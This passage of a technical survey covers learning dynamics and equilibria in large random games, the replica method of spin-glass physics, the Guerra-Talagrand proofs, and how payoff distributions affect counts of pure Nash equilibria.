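The fixed-point equations also show that at the threshold, for every κ, each player uses half of the strategies, the self-overlap is π, and the payoff including the pressure term is zero. A large square zero-sum game has these same values, since it has $u_c=0$ and is therefore at the threshold without any pressure. Every ordinary random game with κ above −1 is in the unstable phase.

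Below $u_c$, players' behavior depends on κ. With identical interests they still converge, but to a point that depends on where they started. For κ below 1, simulations show volatile and possibly chaotic play. Galla used $1/q$ to measure the spread of probability over strategies, and compared its values in long simulations with 500 strategies per population with those in equilibria of 50 by 50 games. The values agree above $u_c$ and differ below it. Every stable fixed point of the learning process is a Nash equilibrium, but most Nash equilibria evidently are not stable fixed points.

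Galla, like Berg, found the equilibria by running the Lemke-Howson algorithm repeatedly, so uneven sampling could account for part of the gap. But it cannot explain why play fails to settle at all when κ is below 1.

### Many players who learn from past rewards

Garnier-Brun and colleagues studied learning in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game itself. Player $i$ keeps a score $Q_i$ for choosing +1 rather than −1. After each round she updates it by

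$$Q_i(t+1)=(1-\ell)\,Q_i(t)+\ell\sum_jJ_{ij}s_j(t),$$

and she next chooses +1 with probability $\frac12[1+\tanh\beta Q_i]$. The score is an average of past incentives over about $1/\ell$ rounds, so ℓ is the rate of memory loss. Everyone moves at the same time.

Each payoff combines a symmetric part, with weight $1-\varepsilon/2$, and an antisymmetric part, with weight $\varepsilon/2$. The antisymmetric parts cancel when summed over players, because one player's gain is the other's loss. The best average reward per player is therefore $0.763\,(2-\varepsilon)$, which falls from 1.526 in the fully reciprocal game to zero in the zero-sum game.

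For a few hundred players who always follow their scores (β → ∞), the outcomes are roughly as follows.

| ε | κ | Long memory (small ℓ) | No memory (ℓ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.8 | 1 to 0.38 | Fixed points, less often as ε rises | Cycles of two rounds |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.38 to −0.38 | Mostly chaos | Chaos |
| 1.2 to 2 | −0.38 to −1 | Longer cycles | Cycles of four rounds |

Memory helps when players' interests agree. Two players who both want to match but start at (+1, −1) will swap places forever if each copies the other's last move. If they instead average over many rounds and one leans less strongly than the other, that player changes sides first, and then they agree. In the competitive games, longer memory lengthens the cycles only in proportion to $1/\sqrt\ell$, so a memory a hundred times as long makes a cycle about ten times as long.

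In the fully reciprocal game with long memory, players reach an average reward of about 1.40, which is 8 per cent below the optimum; the most numerous equilibria give 1.01. A little noise raises the reward further, because it lets the population leave poor equilibria that are easy to reach. If the same payoffs are run from two different sets of starting choices, a player's rewards in the two runs become unrelated as $N$ grows.

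Garnier-Brun and colleagues call the game unlearnable and argue that better learning rules would hardly improve the outcome, since only a planner with enormous computing power could find the optimum. This is a fair summary of what is known about the exact optimum, but Montanari's algorithm could recover nearly all of the missing 8 per cent without such computing power. Whoever runs it must know all the payoffs, however, and the learning players do not.

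The time needed to reach a fixed point or a cycle appears to grow exponentially with the number of players $N$ unless the game is fully reciprocal. In simulations with 128 players and ℓ = 0.1, play sometimes froze even at ε = 1, which cannot happen in the theory for infinitely many players. With infinitely many players, the population loses all trace of its starting choices once ε exceeds about 0.47 (κ below 0.82). At ε = 1 and ℓ = 0.01, the correlation between present and past choices eventually falls by a factor of $e$ every 284 rounds. For ε below about 0.47, play stays close to one arrangement without quite freezing, and at ε = 0.4 the long-run correlation is about 0.995.

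With noise and long memory, all players end up choosing at random if β is low enough. The threshold is β = 1/2 for the reciprocal game, but β = 1 under the Boltzmann distribution. The learning players react to each other's average choices, which already include reactions to their own. This feedback strengthens their bias toward particular choices. In the Boltzmann case, the Onsager reaction term removes it.

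Above the threshold, one can still look for a fixed point of the representative player. In the reciprocal game, this fixed point coincides with a replica-symmetric solution and is wrong for the same reason. Garnier-Brun and colleagues simulated 256 players at ε = 0.1 and found that $q$ matched the full dynamical equations but not their fixed-point solution. The population instead shows ageing, which means that it stays near one arrangement for a time roughly proportional to how long the game has already run, then moves to a quite different one. These moves need no outside event, so a long quiet period is weak evidence that play has reached a lasting equilibrium.

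### Biased players and players who can stay out

Players in this game have no reason to prefer one action apart from what their opponents do. Chan and Galla construct the game from two-by-two payoff tables, one for each pair of players, and find that this lack of bias is a special case. In general, one of a player's actions has a higher average payoff against opponents who choose at random. Summed over all opponents, these payoff differences give each player a fixed random bias with standard deviation Δ.

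Their learning rule adds up payoffs instead of averaging them. When updates are small, and after a rescaling of time, it becomes

$$\frac{dm_i}{dt}=(1-m_i^2)\Big(\sum_jJ_{ij}m_j+h_i-\lambda\log\frac{1+m_i}{1-m_i}\Big),$$

where $h_i$ is the bias and λ is the rate of memory loss divided by the precision β. The last term pulls players towards even mixtures.

Without bias, it is easy to see when random play is stable. Near $m=0$ the logarithm is about $2m$, so a small lasting incentive shifts a player's choice by χ times its size, where $\chi=1/(2\lambda-\kappa\sigma^2\chi)$. The disturbances this causes in other players' incentives grow if σχ is above 1. Setting it equal to 1 gives

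$$\lambda_c=\frac{(1+\kappa)\,\sigma}{2} .$$

For larger λ, every player ends up choosing at random. For smaller λ, Chan and Galla find volatile play when κ is negative and many fixed points when it is positive.

Fast forgetting stabilises play here, whereas Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that long memory helps players to settle. The learning rules explain the difference. Here, payoffs add up, so players who forget slowly accumulate large scores and follow them firmly, which makes a small λ act like low noise. In Garnier-Brun and colleagues' model, β sets the noise separately. The two stability thresholds are the same when λ is identified with $1/(2\beta)$.

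The simulations behind Chan and Galla's phase diagram used 100 players, with 20 games for each setting and 40 starting points for each game. At this size, many runs converge that would not in a much larger population. Given what Garnier-Brun and colleagues found in the large-population limit, the region of many fixed points may be partly a finite-size effect for κ between 0 and about 0.8.

Bias makes learning more stable. At κ = −0.5 and σ = 1, unbiased players need λ above 0.25 to settle. With Δ = 0.5 they settled at λ = 0.2 in a simulated game, and most of them then favoured one action instead of choosing evenly. A player with a strong preference hardly reacts to small changes in what others do, so disturbances spread less. When κ = 0 nobody's choices echo back, and the stability condition is

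$$\frac{\sigma^2}{4\lambda^2}\,\mathbb E_z\Big[\operatorname{sech}^4\Big(\frac{\sqrt{\sigma^2q+\Delta^2}\;z}{2\lambda}\Big)\Big]<1 .$$

For σ = 1, this is the de Almeida-Thouless condition with β = 1/(2λ) and a random bias, even though the game has no potential. With Δ = 0.5, the threshold for λ falls from 0.5 to about 0.28.

In another version, some players may abstain. A fraction $s$ of the players are speculators, who have a single action and decide each round whether to play it. The rest are producers, who always play. A speculator requires an expected payoff above a cost of taking part. Producers never adjust, so their effect on a speculator is a fixed random bias. Replacing producers with speculators therefore makes play less stable at first, but with a positive cost, adding more speculators can make it stable again. Chan and Galla suggest that this happens because speculators then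 have fewer producers to profit from, so most of them stay out, and those who rarely play respond little to disturbances. Simulations at κ = −0.5 and λ = 0.01 show the same return to stability.

### What the number of equilibria predicts

An exponentially large number of equilibria is a good indication that the outcome will be hard to predict. In Galla's model, the number starts to grow exactly where learning becomes unstable. But we can't determine from the number which equilibrium players reach, or whether they reach one.

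Whether learning reaches a type of outcome in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game depends more on how many starting points lead to it than on how many such outcomes exist. If $J_{ij}$ and $J_{ji}$ are independent, each player is satisfied with a given list of choices with probability 1/2, independently of the others. There are $2^N$ lists, so the mean number of pure equilibria is exactly 1. At κ = 0.5, the formula quoted by Garnier-Brun and colleagues gives a mean of about $e^{0.12N}$, or roughly 200,000 for 100 players, yet a very large population at this κ never settles. Learning can also reach rare outcomes. When each round's payoffs have substantial weight in the score, two-round cycles far outnumber equilibria, but groups of a few hundred players with moderate memory still mostly end at equilibria.

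Players may also fail to find an equilibrium even when it is the only one. For ε above 1, the only equilibrium of a very large game is for everyone to choose at random, with an average reward of zero. Players with firm choices and long memories cycle or wander instead, and when they cycle, their average reward is positive.

In *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, Bouchaud (2026) uses such models to argue that economists should ask separately whether an equilibrium exists and whether it can be reached, and that those who assume it is reached quickly bear the burden of proof. He concedes that economic data provide no "smoking gun" for the alternative. The models show that simple learning rules can fail to reach equilibrium in large games with fixed payoffs, but how often people in real markets or organisations face this situation remains an empirical question.

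## Which steps are proved and which payoff distributions are covered

Nobody has rigorously justified the replica method in general. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) sets out the method's steps and concludes that a rigorous treatment remains out of reach. Mathematicians have proved some of the replica method's results by other means.

### What whole-number moments leave open

Even at fixed $N$, knowing $\mathbb E[Z^n]$ for every whole number $n$ may not be enough to determine the average of $\log Z$. Suppose $\log Z$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, so that $\mathbb E[Z^n]=e^{n^2\sigma^2/2}$. Now multiply the probability density of $\log Z$ by $1+\sin(\pi\log Z/\sigma^2)$. The moments become

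$$\mathbb E[Z^n]=e^{n^2\sigma^2/2}\Big(1+e^{-\pi^2/2\sigma^2}\sin\pi n\Big).$$

The moments with $n=1,2,3,\dots$ are unchanged because $\sin\pi n$ is zero at every whole number. But the mean of $\log Z$ has changed from 0 to $\pi e^{-\pi^2/2\sigma^2}$, which is 1.92 when $\sigma^2=10$.

A theorem of Fritz Carlson guarantees that the continuation in $n$ is unique if the moments grow slowly enough with $n$. Ogure and Kabashima (2008), in *On analyticity with respect to the replica number in random energy models*, point out that the coordination game fails this condition, because $\mathbb E[Z^n]^{1/N}$ grows like $e^{Cn^2}$. It grows this fast because Gaussian payoffs can be arbitrarily large. Campellone, Parisi and Virasoro (2009), in *Replica method and finite volume corrections*, note that bounded payoffs would make the continuation unique. Payoffs of $\pm1/\sqrt N$ are bounded and give the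 same limiting free energy as Gaussian ones, as explained below. Non-uniqueness is therefore unlikely to be the reason replica symmetry fails.

Exchanging the limits $n\to0$ and $N\to\infty$ is a more serious problem. At finite $N$, $\mathbb E[Z^n]$ is a smooth function of $n$, but as $N\to\infty$ the formula for its growth rate can change at some $n$ between 0 and 1. A formula found at $n=1,2,3,\dots$ is then wrong below that value, even if the continuation at finite $N$ is unique.

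The analyst also has to guess the form of the overlap matrix. Campellone and colleagues concede that, without solving the model another way, one cannot rule out that a completely different matrix gives the true free energy.

### What Guerra and Talagrand proved

For the coordination game, Francesco Guerra found an argument that avoids all three difficulties. It is easiest to follow with a single overlap value $q$. Give each player a private random incentive $\sqrt q\,z_i$, where the $z_i$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and consider the criterion

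$$\sqrt t\,H(s)+\sqrt{1-t}\,\sqrt q\sum_iz_is_i .$$

At $t=0$ the players have only their private incentives and the free energy is easy to calculate. At $t=1$ they play the coordination game. Integration by parts gives the rate at which $\frac1N\mathbb E[\log Z]$ changes with $t$:

$$\frac{\beta^2}4\Big[(1-q)^2-\mathbb E\big\langle(q_{12}-q)^2\big\rangle_t\Big],$$

where $q_{12}$ is the overlap of two independent outcomes of the same game. Adding up the changes from $t=0$ to $t=1$,

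$$\frac1N\mathbb E[\log Z]=\frac{\beta^2}4(1-q)^2+\mathbb E_z\big[\log(2\cosh\beta\sqrt q\,z)\big]-\frac{\beta^2}4\int_0^1\mathbb E\big\langle(q_{12}-q)^2\big\rangle_t\,dt .$$

The first two terms are the replica-symmetric formula, so its error is exactly the last term, which measures how far the overlap deviates from $q$. That term is never positive, so the formula is an upper bound on $\frac1N\mathbb E[\log Z]$.

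Guerra's 2003 paper *Broken Replica Symmetry Bounds in the Mean Field Spin Glass Model* replaced the single private incentive with nested ones, as in Parisi's scheme. The error is again a sum of squares with a definite sign, so for any number of players, Parisi's value is an upper bound and the average best potential per player cannot exceed 0.763.

Talagrand (2006), in *The Parisi formula*, built on this interpolation to prove that the bound is exact in the large-game limit at every temperature, a proof Guerra had thought was still far off. Chatterjee (2026), in *Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses*, explains that Talagrand considered several copies whose overlaps are forced to stay near prescribed values, and compared games of $N$ and $N-1$ players. The hard part was showing that this constraint does not lower the free energy to leading order for the best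 choice of overlaps.

Chatterjee also describes a theorem of Leonid Pastur and Maria Shcherbina that the replica-symmetric free energy is correct if $\frac1N\sum_im_i^2$, which measures how settled the players' choices are, is self-averaging. That free energy is wrong at low temperature, so in that regime this quantity differs from game to game however many players there are.

These proofs apply only when the criterion is Gaussian for each list of choices, with correlations that depend only on overlaps. They don't cover the loss in a minority game, which is a square of random sums, or the count of mixed equilibria, which contains a determinant. The theorems on the value of zero-sum games use different arguments.

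### Several groups of players

Until recently, the proofs also failed for some close variants of the coordination game. Suppose buyers and sellers each choose $\pm1$ and random payoffs link only buyers to sellers. The correlation between the potentials of two outcomes is then proportional to $xy$, where $x$ and $y$ are the overlaps within the two groups. This function is not convex, so Guerra's error term no longer has a definite sign. In general, with two groups, the function is convex only if the variance of payoffs between the groups is at most the geometric mean of the variances within them.

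In October 2025, Mourrat wrote in *Spin glasses and the Parisi formula* that nobody knew whether the free energy per player even converges for this two-group model. By June 2026, Chen, Issa and Mourrat had proved a formula for any number of groups, provided no player is biased towards one action, in *Free energy of non-convex multi-species spin glasses with centered Ising spins*. Parisi's formula maximises over one set of variables and minimises over another, and the new formula swaps the two sets. Before this, physicists could usually claim only that the answer is one of the stationary values of a certain function, and they had no rule for choosing among them.

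Chen and colleagues note that the formula can fail when the bias is strong enough. It relies on convexity, which is lost if players left to themselves would choose one action more than about 79 per cent of the time. In October, Chen, Ho and Issa (2026), in *A formula for the free energy of non-convex vector spin glasses*, removed the restriction on bias and allowed more than two actions. They minimise over the share of players who choose each action, and it is still not known whether a simpler formula gives the same answer.

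### A game that counting can solve

One game is so simple that the replica method can be checked without these techniques. Each of $N$ players chooses $\pm1$, and all players receive the same payoff, drawn independently for each of the $2^N$ action profiles from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance $N/2$. Physicists know this as Bernard Derrida's random energy model. The variance is almost the same as that of the potential in the coordination game, but here the payoffs are independent even for two profiles that differ in only one player's action.

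The expected number of profiles with a payoff near $xN$ is about $e^{N(\log2-x^2)}$. This is tiny when $x$ exceeds $\sqrt{\log2}\approx0.833$, and below that level the actual number is close to the expected one because the payoffs are independent. The best payoff is therefore about $0.833N$. (Convergence is slow, and with 20 players the average is about $0.77N$.) The partition function adds up $e^{N(\log2-x^2+\beta x)}$ over the available values of $x$. The largest term is at $x=\beta/2$ until that reaches the best payoff, so

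$$\frac1N\log Z\to\begin{cases}\log2+\beta^2/4&\text{if }\beta\le\beta_c=2\sqrt{\log2}\approx1.67,\\[2pt]\beta\sqrt{\log2}&\text{if }\beta\ge\beta_c .\end{cases}$$

Above $\beta_c$ the population is nearly always in one of a few of the best profiles.

In the replica calculation, $m$ copies that choose the same profile contribute $2^Ne^{N\beta^2m^2/4}$ to $\mathbb E[Z^n]$. The simplest arrangements of the $n$ copies give the following results.

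| Profiles chosen by the copies | $\frac1N\log\mathbb E[Z^n]$ | Divided by $n$, as $n\to0$ |
|---|---|---|
| All different | $n(\log2+\beta^2/4)$ | $\log2+\beta^2/4$ |
| All the same | $\log2+n^2\beta^2/4$ | infinite |
| The same within groups of $m$ | $\frac nm(\log2+m^2\beta^2/4)$ | $\frac{\log2}m+\frac{m\beta^2}4$ |

The first two arrangements are replica symmetric. The first gives the right answer up to $\beta_c$ but the annealed answer beyond it, so at β = 5 it gives $-F/N = 1.39$ instead of 0.833. The third is one-step replica symmetry breaking. Its lowest value, at $m=\beta_c/\beta$, is the exact result, $\beta\sqrt{\log2}$. At β = 5, $1-m$ is 2/3, so two independent observers find the population in the same profile two times out of three.

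The whole-number moments are a poor guide even where the annealed answer is right. At β = 1, the first arrangement dominates for $n=1$ and $n=2$, but the second dominates from $n=3$ onwards. For β above $\beta_c$, the second formula holds for real $n$ down to $\beta_c/\beta$, and for smaller $n$ the growth rate is $n\beta\sqrt{\log2}$. Ogure and Kabashima studied this switch in a version with bounded payoffs, where Carlson's theorem makes the continuation unique at finite $N$. They conclude that replica symmetry breaking in such models originates from the switch rather than from a choice between continuations.

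The de Almeida-Thouless test does not detect this failure because it checks only small changes in the overlaps, and the payoffs of two different profiles are unrelated whatever their overlap. The symmetric solution with zero overlap therefore passes the test at every temperature, although it is wrong when $\beta > \beta_c$.

Campellone and colleagues rederive the one-step result using only whole-number moments. They sum over arrangements with groups of every size, then turn the sum into an integral over $m$ in the complex plane. The path crosses the real axis at a right angle, so the integrand's maximum along the path is a minimum along the axis. This explains why the correct $m$ minimises the expression in the table. Their derivation also has gaps, since the series they start from probably diverges.

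Baldwin and Swingle used collections of random energy models to settle how to treat games that also have an ordinary average, such as the population's mean choice. The correct order is to maximise the free energy over the overlaps for each value of that average, then minimise over the average.

### How payoff structure decides the number of equilibria

A profile in the random energy game is a pure equilibrium if its payoff is higher than the payoffs of the $N$ profiles that a single player could switch to. Each of these $N+1$ payoffs is equally likely to be the highest, so the mean number of pure equilibria is $2^N/(N+1)$, or about 50,000 with 20 players. Most of them have payoffs far below that of the best profile, which is about 15. A typical equilibrium's payoff is the highest of 21 random draws, about 6.

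The coordination game has fewer equilibria, about $e^{0.2N}$ compared with roughly $e^{0.69N}$ here, and its best potential is lower, at $0.763N$. A single profile has almost the same payoff distribution in both games, so the difference comes from the correlations between profiles.

If every player instead has a separate independent payoff for each profile, the mean number of pure equilibria is exactly 1, for the same reason as in the pairwise game with independent $J_{ij}$ and $J_{ji}$. This holds for any number $k$ of actions per player, because each of the $k^N$ profiles is an equilibrium with probability $k^{-N}$. Yosef Rinott and Marco Scarsini studied the whole distribution in *On the Number of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Random Games* (2000). Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues, in *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025), summarise the result as convergence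 to a Poisson distribution with mean 1 as the number of players or actions grows. About 37 per cent of large games therefore have no pure equilibrium, and another 37 per cent have exactly one.

*Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) compares five ways of relating the two players' payoff tables, $A$ and $B$. Its formulas give these values.

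| Relation between the tables | Mean number of pure equilibria, 10 strategies each | Chance of none in a very large game |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 37% |
| Symmetric ($B=A^{\mathsf T}$) | 1.9 | 22% |
| Antisymmetric ($B=-A^{\mathsf T}$) | 0.9 | 37% |
| Zero-sum ($B=-A$) | 0.0001 | 100% |
| Common payoffs ($B=A$) | 5.3 | 0% |

These numbers are the same for every continuous payoff distribution, because a pure equilibrium depends only on which payoffs are larger.

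### When only the mean and variance matter

Physicists often state that a replica result depends only on the mean and variance of the payoffs. For the free energy of the coordination game, we can show this with a short argument. We replace the Gaussian $J_{ij}$ one at a time with other independent numbers of the same mean and variance. When we expand $\log Z$ in the payoff being replaced, the first- and second-order terms keep the same average. The third derivative is at most $\beta^3$, and a payoff of typical size $1/\sqrt N$ has a third moment of order $N^{-3/2}$. There are about $N^2/2$ payoffs, so the average of $\log Z$ changes by at most order $\sqrt N$, which is negligible compared with $N$. Philippe Carmona and Yueyun Hu published a proof of this universality in 2006.

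In the replica calculation, non-Gaussian payoffs introduce overlaps among four or more copies. For payoffs of $\pm1/\sqrt N$, these overlaps add only a term of order one to an exponent of order $N$.

The argument fails when interactions are sparse. Suppose each pair of players interacts with probability $c/N$, and each interacting pair has a payoff of $+1$ or $-1$. The third moment is then $c/N$, the bound on the total change is of order $N$, and the overlaps among many copies matter as much as those between two. If players have two partners on average, about 14 per cent have none and are indifferent between their actions, which rarely happens in the dense game.

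The replica calculation cannot even start with some heavy-tailed payoffs. The Cauchy distribution has no finite variance, and $\mathbb E[e^{tJ}]$ is infinite, so the moments the calculation needs do not exist. Randomising also stops reducing risk, because the average of 100 independent Cauchy numbers has the same distribution as one of them. In a 100 by 100 zero-sum game with standard Cauchy payoffs, a player who spreads her probability evenly loses more than 46 to her opponent's best reply in half of all games, compared with about 0.25 for standard Gaussian payoffs. Roberts derived exact formulas, without replicas, for the expected number of equilibria with Cauchy payoffs in both zero-sum and common-payoff games. Cover's formula also still holds, since it needs only symmetry and continuity, so a maximiser with half as many strategies as her opponent is just as unlikely to have the advantage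 in a large Cauchy game as in a large Gaussian one.

Even bounded payoffs can give different results from Gaussian ones for quantities that depend on single entries, such as the number of pure equilibria. Collevecchio and colleagues study two-player games in which each payoff is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Any cell where both players receive 1 is an equilibrium. With 100 strategies each and $p=0.1$, there are about 100 such cells, whereas continuous payoffs with the same mean and variance give one pure equilibrium on average. At $p=0.01$, about 37 rows contain only zeros for the column player, and about 37 columns contain only zeros for the row player. Every cell where such a row and column cross is an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by deviating, so there are well over a thousand equilibria. By contrast, Berg and Engel found almost no difference between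 two-valued and Gaussian payoffs in the value of a zero-sum game, which averages over many entries.

### Typical games, particular games and worst cases

A theorem about typical games applies to a particular game only if its payoff table resembles a random draw. This can be partly checked by comparing the row averages. In an $N$ by $N$ table of independent payoffs, they should vary by about $1/\sqrt N$ times the standard deviation of a single payoff. If they vary much more, some strategies are generally better than others, and the independent model will overstate how many strategies rational players use. Even a perfect match would not determine properties that vary between large random games, such as whether a pure equilibrium exists.

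Worst cases can be far harder than typical ones. Mourrat notes that guaranteeing even a small fixed fraction of the best total in the coordination problem is NP-hard when payoffs are arbitrary. When payoffs are random, Montanari's algorithm gets within any chosen percentage of the best total.

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is also believed to be intractable in the worst case. For Gaussian payoffs, Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta showed that a simple search over pairs of strategies usually finds one quickly. Collevecchio and colleagues explain why this does not guarantee a short average running time. The proven bound on the search's chance of failure shrinks only like $1/\log n$ for $n$ strategies, and when the search fails, the fallback algorithm may need up to about $2.6^n$ steps. Rare games could therefore dominate the mean, as with the annealed average.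 For games with payoffs of 0 and 1, Collevecchio and colleagues found an algorithm that is fast on average for nearly all choices of $p$.

Learning shows a similar contrast. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed that for any learning rule by which each player knows only her own preferences and everyone's last actions, there is a game with a pure equilibrium that play is not guaranteed to reach. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) shows that such games are rare when there are many players. In all but 1.3 per cent of three-player games with a pure equilibrium and very many actions, best responses can lead from any profile that is not a pure equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. With four players the exceptions fall to 0.002 per cent, but with two players nearly all large games are exceptions. The theorem does not bound how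 long play takes to reach equilibrium. It also weights all preference orderings equally, which leaves out the correlations that make the coordination game slow to settle.
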